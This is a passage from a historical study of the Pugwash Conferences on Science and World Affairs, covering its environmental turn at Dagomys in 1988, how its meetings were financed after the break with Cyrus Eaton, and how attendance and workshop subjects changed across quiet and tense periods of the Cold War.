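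Environmental modification, which meant changing the weather or some other natural process to harm an enemy, was a smaller subject. Feld had put weather modification on his list for Sochi under the environment, and by Munich the organisers had moved environmental warfare to arms control. A convention against hostile uses of such techniques had opened for signature in May 1977, three months before Munich, so discussion there could have helped to win support for the convention but could not have shaped its text. The agenda is evidence only that Pugwash paid attention to the problem.

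Research on the climatic effects of nuclear war connected nuclear weapons and the environment most closely. In 1982 and 1983 atmospheric scientists published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool much of the earth, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. If they were right, a nuclear war would also be an environmental disaster for countries that no bomb had hit. These studies did not come out of Pugwash meetings, although the subject would have suited a network of physicists that also wanted to work on the environment. Even the Council's 1988 declaration, which covered both nuclear war and the environment, did not mention nuclear winter.

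### The Dagomys Declaration

The 38th conference met at Dagomys, on the Soviet Black Sea coast, from 29 August to 3 September 1988. Its theme was "Global Problems and Common Security", as Myers (1989) recorded in *Thirty-eighth Pugwash Conference on Science and World Affairs*. On the last day the Council issued a declaration titled "Ensuring the Survival of Civilisation".

In *The Dagomys Declaration* (1988), the Pugwash Council said it was publishing the document because discussion at the conference had convinced members that more people needed to understand how environmental damage, poverty in the South and overconsumption in the North affect each other and the problem of avoiding war. The Council called a separate declaration an "unusual step".

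This was a large change from earlier statements. For Pugwash's 25th anniversary in 1982, Nobel laureates signed a declaration whose appeals to scientists, governments and the public were all about nuclear war. Six years later the Council called on scientists to "expand our concerns to a broader set of interrelated dangers". The two it named were global environmental destruction and the denial of basic needs to a growing majority of people (Pugwash, 1988).

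This did not formally change Pugwash's purpose. Its long-term goals needed the approval of a conference that met every five years, and the next was not due until 1992. The Council also promised that the wider concerns would not weaken the commitment to arms reduction, and still called the avoidance of war Pugwash's "core concern". It did not explain how Pugwash could take on more environmental work without cutting back its work on weapons.

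One reason the Council gave for treating environmental damage as a danger comparable to war was that it could lead to a massive catastrophe even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. Poverty pushed many countries into farming and industrial practices that harmed the environment. Population growth and heavy consumption in industrial countries added to the harm. Rising energy use was a common factor in many of the results, including climate change, ozone loss, acid rain and water pollution. These problems, together with deforestation, soil erosion and the extinction of species, would reduce the number of people the earth could support.

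The Council's other reason was that environmental damage would make war more likely, because rising seas, forced migration and repeated crop failures would increase tension between countries.

The argument about catastrophe has better support. The Council could show that climate change might kill or displace a great many people without showing that it leads to war. But the argument also takes Pugwash well beyond the manifesto's purpose of preventing war. If any danger on that scale belongs on the agenda, so do pandemics, and the Council would have needed some other way to choose among such dangers.

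The argument about war stays closer to the original purpose, but the Council offered no evidence for it, partly because the declaration is only about a page long. Still, the declaration has the same gap as the earlier statements on development, since the Council did not explain how a crop failure would bring nuclear powers into conflict.

Its broad recommendations included better farming methods, strict regulation of industry, renewable energy, reforestation, population planning and less use of fossil fuels. The Council gave no targets or dates for most of these. It was specific only about the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which it wanted governments to strengthen until they had eliminated chlorofluorocarbons. It also left out nuclear power, although its members knew this energy source best and it had the clearest connection to weapons. Members may have disagreed about it, since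 some people saw reactors as a way to burn less coal and others saw them as a way to acquire nuclear weapons.

### Who wrote it?

Pugwash issued the declaration in the Council's name and did not identify a drafter. The Council's 26 members included Rotblat, Kaplan, Feld and Philip Smith of the Netherlands, who was probably the Smith invited to convene the environmental group at Munich 11 years earlier.

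The most likely principal author is the chairman, the American scientist John Holdren. He had attended Pugwash meetings since 1973 and chaired its Executive Committee from 1987, according to his biography for the Tyler Prize, an environmental award. The declaration describes energy use, his specialty, as a "key link" among environmental problems. It also contains much the same analysis that Holdren and the biologist Paul Ehrlich had put forward in the early 1970s, when they argued that environmental damage depends on population, how much people consume and which technologies they use. This evidence is only circumstantial, and by 1988 many other scientists thought along similar lines.

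Ehrlich was also at Dagomys, where he spoke for the Club of Earth, a group of 11 American population biologists, and ranked stopping population growth second only to avoiding nuclear war, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists in Warning to Humanity*. The Council did not adopt that ranking and treated population growth as one cause among several, alongside overconsumption in rich countries. Members from India, Egypt, Nigeria, Zambia and Brazil may have insisted on this balance, or the Council may have thought it more accurate.

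Pugwash was also not the first to present the environment as a security problem. Two months earlier, a conference in Toronto had discussed climate change under the title *The Changing Atmosphere: Implications for Global Security* (World Meteorological Organization [WMO], 1988). The WMO and the UN Environment Programme had both taken part, and they could bring governments together to act on the results. Pugwash added the link between this argument and Russell and Einstein's warning about nuclear war.

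### What Kaplan asked Gorbachev for

At the end of September, Martin Kaplan, now secretary-general, wrote to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who had sent the conference a message. In *Letter to Gorbachev*, Kaplan (1988) enclosed the conference report, mentioned its special declaration on the environment, and then made two requests about weapons.

He wanted the Soviet Union to give up chemical weapons without waiting for a treaty, and to let other countries watch it destroy its stocks. He compared this with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. He also wanted American specialists to visit Sverdlovsk, where a 1979 anthrax outbreak had led the United States to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Kaplan believed that infected meat had caused the outbreak. In 1994, after finally investigating in Sverdlovsk, Meselson and his colleagues concluded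 that the anthrax had escaped from a military site.

Kaplan said he picked these points because early action on them could soon help arms control. His choice also reflected his own long work on the subject, so it does not prove that the Council cared little about the environment. But it illustrates a practical difference between the subjects. On chemical weapons, Pugwash could ask Gorbachev for a specific decision that he could make himself and that might speed up a negotiation already in progress. The environmental declaration contained no comparable request to him.

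### The workshops after the Cold War

Environmental work continued after the Soviet Union broke up. By 2003 Pugwash was organising eight to 12 meetings a year and divided its workshops among four fields: nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, regional conflict, and "Energy, the Environment and the Social Responsibility of Scientists". The last field covered climate change and the world's future energy needs, and included two workshops in Cuba on public health and medical research.

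The Cuban meetings fitted awkwardly under energy and the environment, but they suited Pugwash because scientists could discuss a shared interest when officials from the two hostile governments, American and Cuban, found it difficult. The work produced at least one publication, a June 2001 briefing on how the American embargo affected medical cooperation, and gave Pugwash a specific policy to criticise.

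The results of Pugwash's work on climate and energy are much harder to identify. The organisation's history for the Nobel Prize website, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, claims a useful background role in seven agreements on weapons, from the Partial Test Ban Treaty to the Chemical Weapons Convention. For the environmental workshops, it lists only the subjects discussed. Pugwash had every reason to mention an environmental success there, so the omission is fairly good evidence that it had none of the same importance. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Pugwash Conferences* also names weapons treaties when it describes the movement's vital contributions.

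The strengthening of the Montreal Protocol is the best candidate for an environmental result of Pugwash's work. In 1990 the protocol's members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, as the Pugwash Council had asked at Dagomys. But evidence of damage to the ozone layer had grown quickly, and governments already had official scientific assessments and regular meetings to revise the protocol. The Council's request is the only thing that connects Pugwash with their decision.

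This is much weaker than the evidence for the long series of chemical weapons workshops. In 1976 Pugwash described its work towards a chemical ban as an example of the "unique type of contribution" it could make, and mentioned its technical expertise. Governments had less need of such help on climate. In late 1988 the WMO and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, through which hundreds of scientists could advise governments directly. Pugwash would have had to find a narrower problem that the panel could not deal with, such as a dispute between two governments that refused to share data.

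### When did weapons come back?

Weapons and war never really left Pugwash's agenda, so it did not return to them at any single moment. The 1988 declaration was a high point in its attention to the environment, but the leaders who issued it soon resumed making specific appeals about conflicts and arms.

Holdren, an energy specialist, led Pugwash through the first half of the 1990s without making energy its main business. In 1990, after Iraq had annexed Kuwait, the Executive Committee agreed on a statement by telephone and fax. Pugwash said it wanted to be heard while governments were still deciding how to respond. In June 1992 nine members of the committee, with Holdren in the chair, asked Presidents Bush and Yeltsin for a permanent ban on nuclear tests, as Spector reported in *Top Scientists Send Nuclear Test Ban Plea To Bush, Yeltsin*. In 1995, when Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize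 for its nuclear work, Holdren's *Arms Limitation and Peace Building in the Post-Cold-War World* was its Nobel lecture.

Meetings at the end of the decade followed the same pattern. In June 1998 Pugwash held a symposium on human security in southern Africa. In early summer 2000 participants met in St Petersburg and Petrozavodsk to discuss naval nuclear weapons and the future of the Russian and American weapons complexes (Pugwash, 2000).

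Pugwash's stated purpose became narrower some time after 2003, although regional conflict and weapons had already dominated its practical work for years. In 2003 its official description still referred to reducing the danger of armed conflict and "seeking cooperative solutions for global problems", and the second phrase clearly covers climate change. Today Pugwash gives its aim as "a world free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction and of war", and refers to shared solutions for "global security challenges", but does not name the environment.

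Pugwash's *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025) belongs to this narrower agenda. The Council issued it on 5 November, 80 years after the atomic bombings, and warned that nuclear-armed states were expanding and modernising their arsenals and that leaders were openly threatening nuclear attacks. It also condemned recent conventional strikes on nuclear facilities for violating a commitment not to attack facilities under international safeguards, rather than for the radiation they could release.

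The current statement of purpose does not name artificial intelligence either. Participants who wanted Pugwash to work on it, or to revive the work on climate, could appeal to one of the organisation's listed values, responsibility, under which states and scientists must ensure that new technology serves humanity and does no harm. This wording is general enough to let Pugwash take up almost any technology, but it does not oblige anyone to prepare papers, find experts or keep a working group going.

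## Who paid, and whether new subjects brought new money

Adding a subject to its agenda cost Pugwash almost nothing, but someone had to pay for the meetings on it. A broad agenda might help a network survive by attracting donors who would never have paid for work on nuclear weapons. Their money would be most useful in the core budget, which covers offices, staff, the newsletter and travel for participants who cannot afford it. Project money covers a single conference or study and ends with it.

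### Eaton's money and his office

Days after Russell read out the manifesto in July 1955, Cyrus Eaton offered to finance a conference, provided the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) describes how Russell and his colleagues rejected this condition and a similar one from the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted them to meet in Monte Carlo. They went back to Eaton only after a plan to meet in New Delhi fell through. Even then, they insisted on keeping their conference separate from the other gatherings he held at the lodge.

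Eaton alone paid for the first two conferences, in Pugwash in 1957 and at Lac Beauport, Quebec, in March 1958. The organisers found Austrian money for the third, in Kitzbühel and Vienna that September. Perry Robinson traces most of it to a foundation run by Bruno Kreisky, a future Austrian chancellor. About a dozen donors gave only $24,000 for the American participants' travel to Austria, and $10,000 of that came from Eaton.

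Eaton's staff were nearly as valuable as his money. His assistant, Betty Royon, and her secretaries processed almost 1,000 pages of papers and minutes at Lac Beauport alone. They also compiled the proceedings after each conference and sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists around the world. In July 1959 the organisers held a conference at Baden, near Vienna, without Eaton's money or his office. Rotblat later thought it less effective than the earlier ones, "probably because of the lack of proper organization".

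A month later the scientists returned to Pugwash for the conference on chemical and biological weapons. This was the first time Pugwash widened its agenda, and Eaton, who had paid for the nuclear meetings, paid again. Sachse takes the return to Eaton as a sign of how short of funds the organisers were.

### Why the scientists broke with Eaton

Eaton was a rich capitalist who openly admired the Soviet Union. In May 1958 he said on American television that his country's surveillance of its citizens was more extensive than Hitler's. He visited the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that autumn and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. He talked about the scientists' conferences and his own retreats as if they were one series, so newspapers often reported his opinions as those of Pugwash.

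This worried the American members of the Continuing Committee most. Eugene Rabinowitch wanted Pugwash to carry ideas between governments, and he thought it could do so only if officials trusted it. He and his American colleagues also believed that the connection with Eaton put off other American donors. They tried to rename the conferences, but the rest of the committee never agreed.

The Soviet members saw less of a problem. Aleksandr Topchiev pointed out that there would have been no meetings without Eaton, and thought a competent press officer could correct any false impressions. Cecil Powell, a British member, wanted to avoid a formal break because he and others feared what Eaton might say about Pugwash in the press if they made an enemy of him.

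Pugwash broke with Eaton in September 1960, during an American presidential campaign. A news agency quoted him as saying that "his" conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists to the United States. Rabinowitch, Bentley Glass and Harrison Brown replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. They listed what Eaton had paid for but denied that he had ever had a say in the content. In future he could attend only as a guest, and Pugwash would not let him support any event. The committee also ended Royon's administrative role.

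The Americans had something to gain by this. Jerome Wiesner told the committee that September that the Americans had spent two years trying to win their government's support and now seemed close to getting it. Wiesner, soon to be President Kennedy's science adviser, attended the Moscow conference in late November. Sachse believes the conference succeeded only because the others had accepted the Americans' conditions. She may be right, but the election was over by then, which would have made the trip less risky for American scientists anyway.

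Pugwash gave up its most generous donor because he put its access to officials at risk. New donors could therefore also harm its influence, whatever subject they wanted to fund.

### How Pugwash paid its way afterwards

After Eaton, the national groups bore most of the cost. The group that hosted a meeting usually paid for it, and the groups that sent people usually found the money for their travel. At Sochi in 1969, the Soviet Academy of Sciences paid for the participants' accommodation but not their wives', which Feld said cost about $20 a day. At that rate, six days' accommodation for the 119 participants, observers and science writers would have cost about $14,000, more than a third of what the US committee needed for a year.

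According to Perry Robinson, the central organisation's income came mainly from voluntary levies on the national groups and its own fund-raising. Pugwash's 2003 history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, lists individuals, foundations and governments as contributors. Academies of science sponsored or administered several of the national groups.

Pugwash also relied heavily on unpaid work. In 1965 Rotblat edited the newsletter from his home in north-west London. Feld ran the US committee while working as a physicist at MIT, and Martin Kaplan led the work on chemical and biological weapons while employed by the World Health Organization. In 2003 all the officers were still unpaid, and Pugwash had only three full-time staff in four offices.

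This arrangement kept central costs low, but a study group could meet only where a national group was willing and able to pay. The chemical weapons study group met 14 times between 1981 and early 1992, and 11 of those meetings were in Geneva, where the Swiss group was the usual host. If the Swiss had run out of money or interest, the study group would have had to find another host while governments were negotiating the treaty.

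### The American accounts for 1969

Feld reported on the US committee's finances on 11 November 1969, two weeks after the Sochi conference. His figures, most of them approximate, show that the committee had little money to spare.

| Purpose | Amount | Position in November 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget for the year | $40,000 | $20,000 from the Ford Foundation, $10,000 from other donors, $10,000 missing |
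| Committee's share of the 1970 conference | $15,000 | Still to raise |
| Bringing two Biafrans and a Nigerian to Sochi | $5,000 | Advanced by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, still to repay |

The committee therefore had to find about $30,000, three-quarters of a year's regular budget. It would have needed far more if the Adlai Stevenson Institute, a research centre in Chicago, had not agreed to raise most of the money for the 1970 conference. Nine years after breaking with Eaton, the Americans again depended heavily on one donor, Ford, which had promised its grant only for 1969 and 1970.

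The regular budget was the closest the committee had to core funding. The committee mainly arranged for Americans to attend Pugwash meetings, whether on missiles, energy or the role of scientists. Feld did not explain why Ford supported it. Ford was also financing agricultural research in Asia then, so the committee's interest in development may have helped, but its weapons specialists may have helped too. The grant application, or Ford's reasons for approving it, would be much better evidence.

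The committee spent the $5,000 for the African scientists before it had found anyone to cover the cost, and the subject was the Nigerian civil war, which had little to do with nuclear weapons. Feld thought the money would prove "extremely worthwhile" if the participants could convey the discussions to their governments and help to end the fighting. The war ended two months later, when Biafra surrendered.

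For expenses like this, Feld depended mainly on gifts from individuals. Every year he wrote to the Americans who had attended Pugwash meetings, asking them to donate through the American Academy, which made their gifts tax-exempt. A wider agenda could have helped by giving him more people to ask, such as a nutritionist or an oceanographer who had come to one conference. But he did not break down the $10,000 he had raised, which included money from foundations and possibly the Academy as well as individuals. Even if people who came for the new subjects gave generously, they could have supplied only a small part of the budget.

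### Sponsors for the new subjects

Several sponsors supported work on the newer subjects. The last column below is a judgement about whether each sponsor would have paid for nuclear work, based on its other activities.

| Subject | Sponsor | What it supported | Would it have paid for nuclear work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBW | Cyrus Eaton | The 1959 conference | Yes, he already had |
| CBW | World Health Organization | Kaplan's unofficial part in the work | Probably not |
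| CBW | Swedish Parliament | SIPRI, including its biological weapons project | Probably |
| CBW | US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | A scheme for tracing phosphorus through industry | Yes, nuclear arms control was part of its job |
| CBW | Finnish foreign ministry | Research in Helsinki on verifying a chemical treaty | Unclear |
| Development | Haile Selassie I Foundation | The Addis Ababa conference | Probably not |

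Sweden provided the most money. Hannes Alfvén told the Venice conference in 1965 that the planners of the new peace institute wanted the government to finance it but not control it. According to Perry Robinson, the prospect of this money encouraged Pugwash to take up practical research on biological weapons. By October 1965 Carl-Göran Hedén had funds to start preparing the trial inspections.

Sweden had its own reasons to help, since its foreign ministry would soon propose international talks on CBW and its general staff wanted the study group's help in strengthening the Geneva Protocol. But SIPRI is a weak example of a sponsor that only a new subject could attract, because the Swedish Parliament was paying for peace research in general, and by May 1969 the institute had also published a report on detecting underground nuclear tests. The money also went to SIPRI rather than to Pugwash.

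Finland's foreign ministry supported a research project that grew out of the Finnish Pugwash group. The project began as a way to supply SIPRI and Pugwash with scientific data, and its researchers helped organise the study group's comparisons between laboratories. The ministry may well have paid because the subject was chemical weapons, which Finnish chemists could study in their own laboratories. But the grant funded research in Helsinki and elsewhere, and Pugwash received none of it, though it benefited from the results.

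The Haile Selassie I Foundation, the Ethiopian emperor's charity, is the clearest example of a new subject attracting a new sponsor. In July 1965 Pugwash announced that the foundation would sponsor a conference on "Science in Aid of Developing Countries", for about 70 people, most of them from such countries. The foundation probably would not have paid for a discussion of missile defence. Its sponsorship also saved another national group the expense of hosting Pugwash's annual conference.

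WHO contributed staff time rather than money. Two successive directors-general supported Kaplan's work on chemical and biological weapons, although he took part in Pugwash unofficially. He would have needed a different justification for spending so much time on nuclear strategy. Pugwash could hardly afford staff, so decades of work by an experienced scientist may have been worth more to it than a grant.

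The table omits energy and the environment because *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* describes the workshops on these subjects without naming their sponsors. An energy ministry or an environmental foundation might have paid for some of them, and would then belong in the table with the Haile Selassie I Foundation.

National groups were willing to host meetings on other subjects. In his November 1969 report, Feld listed eight symposia planned for the following year, three of which had definite dates. Of these three, the one in Poland was about arms control, the one in West Germany was about protein, and the one in the Netherlands was about scientific cooperation. Three meetings are too few to show that the newer subjects were easier to finance, but they suggest that a host could find money for a meeting unrelated to weapons.

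### Did any of the money reach the core?

There is no sign that any of these sponsors paid into the core budget. Each supported a conference, a research project or an employee, and none gave the secretariat money to spend in a year when nobody offered to host a meeting.

New subjects could still have helped the core indirectly. SIPRI published the papers of several chemical weapons workshops, which saved Pugwash the work and expense. A national group with more active members might also have paid a larger levy. But the scientists who joined through the development work often came from countries with little money for research and needed help with their fares, as some did before Sochi. In 2003 the central organisation still often paid for people from developing countries to attend.

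Development may therefore have cost the core budget more than it brought in, which counts against the idea that new subjects subsidised the nuclear work. Even so, taking it up would not have been a mistake, since Pugwash could hardly discuss poor countries without inviting people from them.

Pugwash may also have survived the quiet years because it cost little to run. Its officers were unpaid, its staff was tiny and hosts paid for their own meetings, so it could lose a large donor without closing. Low costs would have helped a purely nuclear network too, as long as its national groups were willing to keep hosting.

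Settling whether new subjects brought new money would require Pugwash's central accounts from the 1970s to the 1990s, with general donations separated from grants for particular projects, but none of the sources cited here includes them. The accounts should show whether Pugwash had new donors in the 1970s and how much it received in the 1980s, when American foundations greatly increased their spending on preventing nuclear war. If foundations were giving generously for nuclear work in those years, Pugwash had less need of other subjects to raise money.

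The years after 1991 would be the best test of whether a broad agenda protected Pugwash's finances, because nuclear war had become a less urgent cause for donors and Pugwash still worked on many subjects. If it did, Pugwash's income should have held up better than that of groups that worked only on nuclear weapons, and the difference should have come from donors interested in its other subjects. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest American funders of nuclear policy work, left the field in the early 2020s, but that period is a weaker test because Pugwash had by then narrowed its stated purpose to weapons, war and security.

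## Who took part, and whether numbers held in quiet years

Pugwash needed people to keep attending as much as it needed money. Its membership figures cannot show whether they did, because it never removed anyone for not attending.

### What it meant to be a member

Anyone who attended one meeting became a member, or Pugwashite, so the total could fall only when members died. Members received the newsletter and could vote every five years for the Continuing Committee, as Alfvén explained in 1971, but they had no duties.

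In June 1987 Dorothy Hodgkin, the British chemist who was then president of Pugwash, said in an Athens speech printed in the Pugwash newsletter that about 2,200 scientists from 85 countries had come to meetings. By the summer of 1997 Pugwash had more than 3,000 living members, according to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Forums and Conferences*. Total attendance at more than 225 meetings was about 10,000, or roughly three meetings per member.

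Members varied widely around that average. Robert McNamara, the former American defence secretary, attended 24 meetings between 1982 and 2004, according to Pugwash History (2009). He counted as one member, as did someone who went to Kitzbühel in 1958 and never attended again.

Barnaby gave a much lower figure in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* (1987), writing that only about 1,000 research scientists had ever been to a Pugwash conference. If he meant only the annual conferences, he and Hodgkin could both be right, and more than half the members would have attended only workshops and symposia. Barnaby thought Pugwash was already fading because it failed to attract young scientists. Pugwash had decided in 1970 to set up a student network, and its anniversary newsletter, Pugwash (2007), attributes much of the organization's survival to its success with younger people. Neither source gives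 any ages, which would show more clearly than the membership total whether Pugwash attracted young people.

### How many people came

Attendance at each conference is a better measure of activity, but comparisons between years need care because the conferences Pugwash held every fifth year were larger than the others.

| Year | Conference | Participants | Countries | Larger five-yearly meeting? |
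|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Pugwash | 22 | 10 | No |
| 1958 | Kitzbühel and Vienna | 84 | – | No |
| 1964 | Karlovy Vary | 74 | – | No |
| 1967 | Ronneby | About 200 | Over 40 | Yes |
| 1969 | Sochi | 101 scientists | 39 planned | No |
| 1992 | Berlin | 274 | – | Yes |
| 2002 | La Jolla, California | About 225 | 40 | Yes |

Sochi had about half as many participants in 1969 as Ronneby had two years earlier, but Sochi was an ordinary conference, so the difference does not show that Pugwash was shrinking. Attendance at the ordinary conferences in the table grew only from 84 in 1958 to 101 in 1969, with a dip in 1964, the year after the partial test ban. The figures also differ in whom they count. Including observers and science writers raises the Sochi total from 101 to 119.

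The 1992 conference in Berlin had the highest attendance, a year after the Soviet Union broke up, so the end of the Cold War did not immediately reduce numbers. The five-yearly conference in 2002 was about 50 people smaller. Pugwash had cancelled its 2001 conference after the September 11 attacks and held two in 2002, which may have divided the participants between the two meetings.

The table has no figure from the 1970s, the most useful quiet period for this test, but the number of meetings can partly fill the gap. *Participants in the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs meetings, 1957–2007* (Butcher, Milne and Vaughn, 2007) lists every meeting that the international organisation arranged, by five-year period. The totals for the seven periods from 1957 to 1992 are 14, 19, 24, 23, 35, 32 and 45.

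Pugwash held almost as many meetings in 1972–77 as in the five years before. The number began to rise while détente was still going on, with 16 meetings between August 1977 and July 1979. In the 1990s the pace fell from about nine meetings a year to about seven, then recovered. In the ten years to 2007, Pugwash held 79 workshops and ten annual conferences.

Pugwash held its large conferences two years apart between 2011 and 2017, with up to 300 people at the most recent ones. It planned the next for Doha in March 2020 but held none until November 2025, according to its own list. The pandemic probably explains why the Doha meeting did not go ahead, but it hardly explains an eight-year gap. A lack of nuclear danger does not explain it either, since Russia invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats during that time. Pugwash had also narrowed its stated purpose by then, but the gap alone does not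 show that a broader purpose would have kept the conferences going.

### New countries and new disciplines

Of the 22 scientists who met in 1957, only the one from China came from a poor country. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* records that the number of national groups grew from 22 in 1967 to some 50 by 2003. New subjects contributed to this growth, but so did quotas, hosts and deliberate recruitment.

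Feld reported that in February 1969 the Executive Committee had set national quotas for the Sochi conference, dividing 117 places among 39 countries. The 13 developing countries, not counting China, received only 16 places between them, fewer than the Soviet hosts alone. Because the committee assigned places by country, Kenya or Chile would have had a place even if development had not been on the agenda. By 1971 developing countries also held three of the 17 seats on the Continuing Committee.

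Work on development helped Pugwash find people in developing countries. Alfvén said in 1971 that it had established good contacts there after the conferences in Udaipur and Addis Ababa. The list of meetings is stronger evidence. Between 1973 and 1979 Pugwash held nine workshops and symposia on development, six of them in developing countries (Peru, Egypt, Tanzania, India, Morocco and Ghana). It held none on any other subject in a developing country during those years.

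The May 1978 meeting in Cape Coast, Ghana, was about feeding Africa. The following January, Pugwash announced that Ghana had its own committee. The subject may have led Ghanaian scientists to form the committee, or scientists who already wanted one may have offered to host a meeting on what mattered most to them. In either case, a symposium on missile defence would probably not have met in Cape Coast.

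Recruitment also took effort and money. In 1967 the American committee expected the central office's budget to rise about fourfold, partly to help scientists from smaller and poorer countries attend. Before the 1979 conference in Mexico City, the Mexican group made a special effort to attract experts on the security of developing countries, knowing that plenty of people who understood the superpowers would be there.

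Physicists dominated the early meetings, but by 1971 Alfvén noted a growing number of biologists and social scientists. Many of the biologists came because the agenda now included chemical and biological weapons. It is harder to tell whether the new subjects drew the social scientists, because many of them came to discuss war.

In December 1978, for example, Pugwash held a workshop in Geneva on how leaders behave in a crisis that might lead to nuclear war. Participants discussed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, among other things. Pugwash invited political scientists and psychiatrists as well as physicists, since the question was about people under stress rather than weapons.

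By the late 1980s natural scientists could be a minority at Pugwash meetings. In May 1987, 48 people attended a symposium on European security at Mrągowo, Poland. Judging by the posts in the participant list, 16 worked in natural science, about 18 worked in social science, law, peace research or international affairs, and eight were politicians, officials, diplomats or the like. The fields of the other six are unclear. One symposium cannot represent Pugwash as a whole, especially one on a political subject. But European security had been on the agenda since the early 1960s, so Pugwash would probably have become less of a physicists' network even if it had never discussed food or pollution.

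### Did other subjects fill the gap?

If the wider agenda kept Pugwash going, newer subjects should have taken up a larger share of its meetings when nuclear war attracted less attention. The table below compares the quieter years of the 1970s with 1982–87, when fear of nuclear war was high, and with the first years after the Cold War.

It sorts the workshops and symposia on Butcher and colleagues' list by title and leaves out the annual conferences, which covered many subjects at once. A title that combines an older subject with a newer one, such as "Peace and Development in Africa", goes under the newer one. A title that mentions only the security of a region goes under security, even if the region is poor.

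| Subject in the title | Sept 1972–Apr 1977 | Aug 1982–June 1987 | Sept 1992–Oct 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Other weapons, conflict and security | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Development, including debt | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Energy and environment | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ethics, scientific cooperation and other subjects | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **27** | **25** |

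In the 1970s, ten of the 18 workshops and symposia either had nothing to do with weapons or security or combined them with a newer subject. In 1982–87 only one of 27 fell into either group, a symposium in Lima on foreign debt. This is the pattern one would expect if the argument for a broad agenda is right. Without the ten meetings in the 1970s, Pugwash would have held only eight workshops and symposia in almost five years, four of them on chemical weapons.

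The result depends partly on how the titles are classified. Three from the 1970s, one each on Africa, the nuclear fuel cycle and military technology in developing countries, could go under weapons or security instead. Three from the 1980s, on security and crises in Africa and Latin America, could count as work on developing countries. Moving all six narrows the difference, but the newer subjects still had a clearly larger share in the quieter period, with seven of 18 titles against four of 27.

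Pugwash evidently put its newer subjects aside when the nuclear danger grew, and the change was sudden. It held its first workshop on nuclear forces in January 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and had held 15 by June 1987. It held no workshop or symposium on development between its March 1979 workshop on disarmament and development and the Lima symposium in February 1987. Energy and the environment also disappeared from the titles.

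But development may have declined as a topic because there was no similar event to prepare for after the United Nations conference of August 1979. Its earlier growth may also have come more from pressure by developing countries than from a lack of nuclear work.

After the Cold War, Pugwash stayed busy mainly by working on chemical and biological weapons and on conflicts. Nuclear weapons had a smaller share of the meetings in the 1990s than in 1982–87, but development, energy and the remaining subjects together accounted for only six of 25. Chemical and biological weapons had as many meetings as nuclear ones. Most of the rest dealt with conflict, including the Middle East, the Balkans and ethnic violence.

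### Hosts, friends and people who changed subjects

Butcher and colleagues point out that the list also reflects who was willing to host a meeting. All 15 workshops on nuclear forces met in Geneva, and Pugwash might have held fewer without the Swiss group, however worried people were. A development symposium in Dar es Salaam in the 1970s may have taken place because Tanzanian scientists could host it, rather than because anyone in Pugwash was looking for a topic to replace nuclear weapons.

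A count of titles also gives a workshop with ten people the same weight as a symposium with 48. It leaves out meetings that national groups organised for themselves, and the anniversary newsletter's editors warned that their lists were incomplete. The list does agree with at least one independent total, Pugwash's report to its readers at the time that it had held six meetings in the first half of 1988. But a total cannot show that influential people have left, as some American and Soviet specialists did for a narrower forum, if others take their places.

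People may have kept returning for reasons that had little to do with the agenda. Perry Robinson saw no obvious reward for ordinary participants except the pleasure of meeting old friends. He suspected that many felt a "double loyalty", to their country and to a science that should serve everyone, and that Pugwash helped them reconcile the two. Rotblat, Kaplan and others attributed its success to the free time, excursions and remote places that let people get to know each other. If they were right, a network that discussed only nuclear issues could have kept its participants through a quiet decade in the same way.

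The stronger evidence is that some people who came for a newer subject later worked on the older ones. The Mrągowo list includes several who had worked on chemical or biological weapons: Herbert Marcovich, who had joined the discussions of biological weapons in 1965, and Jorma Miettinen and Oleg Reutov from the chemical weapons group. In 1987 they were discussing how to keep the peace in Europe. This is evidence that the work on chemical and biological weapons brought people into other security work, though Miettinen was a radiochemist and might have joined Pugwash anyway.

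There is no equally clear case from development. The most likely one at Mrągowo is the Mexican economist Miguel Wionczek, but the list does not show what first brought him to Pugwash. The full record of participants could settle the question, because it links each person to the meetings they attended. A researcher could count how many people whose first meeting in the 1970s was about development later came to a workshop on nuclear forces.

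## Whether the wider agenda cost Pugwash influence

Attendance figures cannot show whether governments were listening to Pugwash. A critic of the wider agenda could accept the figures and still argue that Pugwash filled its conferences with people who had no say in nuclear policy and lost the attention of those who did.

### The case against breadth

Several people who knew Pugwash well criticised it. In March 1969 Feld told his American colleagues that he had complained in Moscow about the "inadequate preparation of Symposia", and that the Executive Committee had not dealt with the problem satisfactorily. Ten years later Martin Kaplan, by then secretary-general, admitted in the Pugwash newsletter that working groups at some recent conferences had not been focused or productive enough. In 1987 Barnaby wrote that Pugwash had "already begun to fade away", with its goal of complete nuclear disarmament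 "totally unfulfilled".

The Nobel committee's 1995 citation also seems to support the critics. The committee praised Pugwash and Rotblat for their efforts "to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics" and eventually to eliminate them. It named none of the subjects Pugwash had added since 1959.

Together these make it plausible that Pugwash took on more subjects than a small committee could prepare, that its discussions became vague and busy specialists stopped coming, and that by its thirtieth anniversary it was relying on the reputation of its early nuclear work. The dates also fit this account. Feld complained about five years after Udaipur, Kaplan wrote after a conference at which most working groups had energy or the environment on their agenda, and Barnaby wrote after two decades of work on development. American arms control specialists had also found a smaller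 forum, as one would expect if Pugwash had become less useful to them.

### What the critics actually blamed

Of these critics, only Kaplan blamed the range of subjects, and he thought it was only part of the problem.

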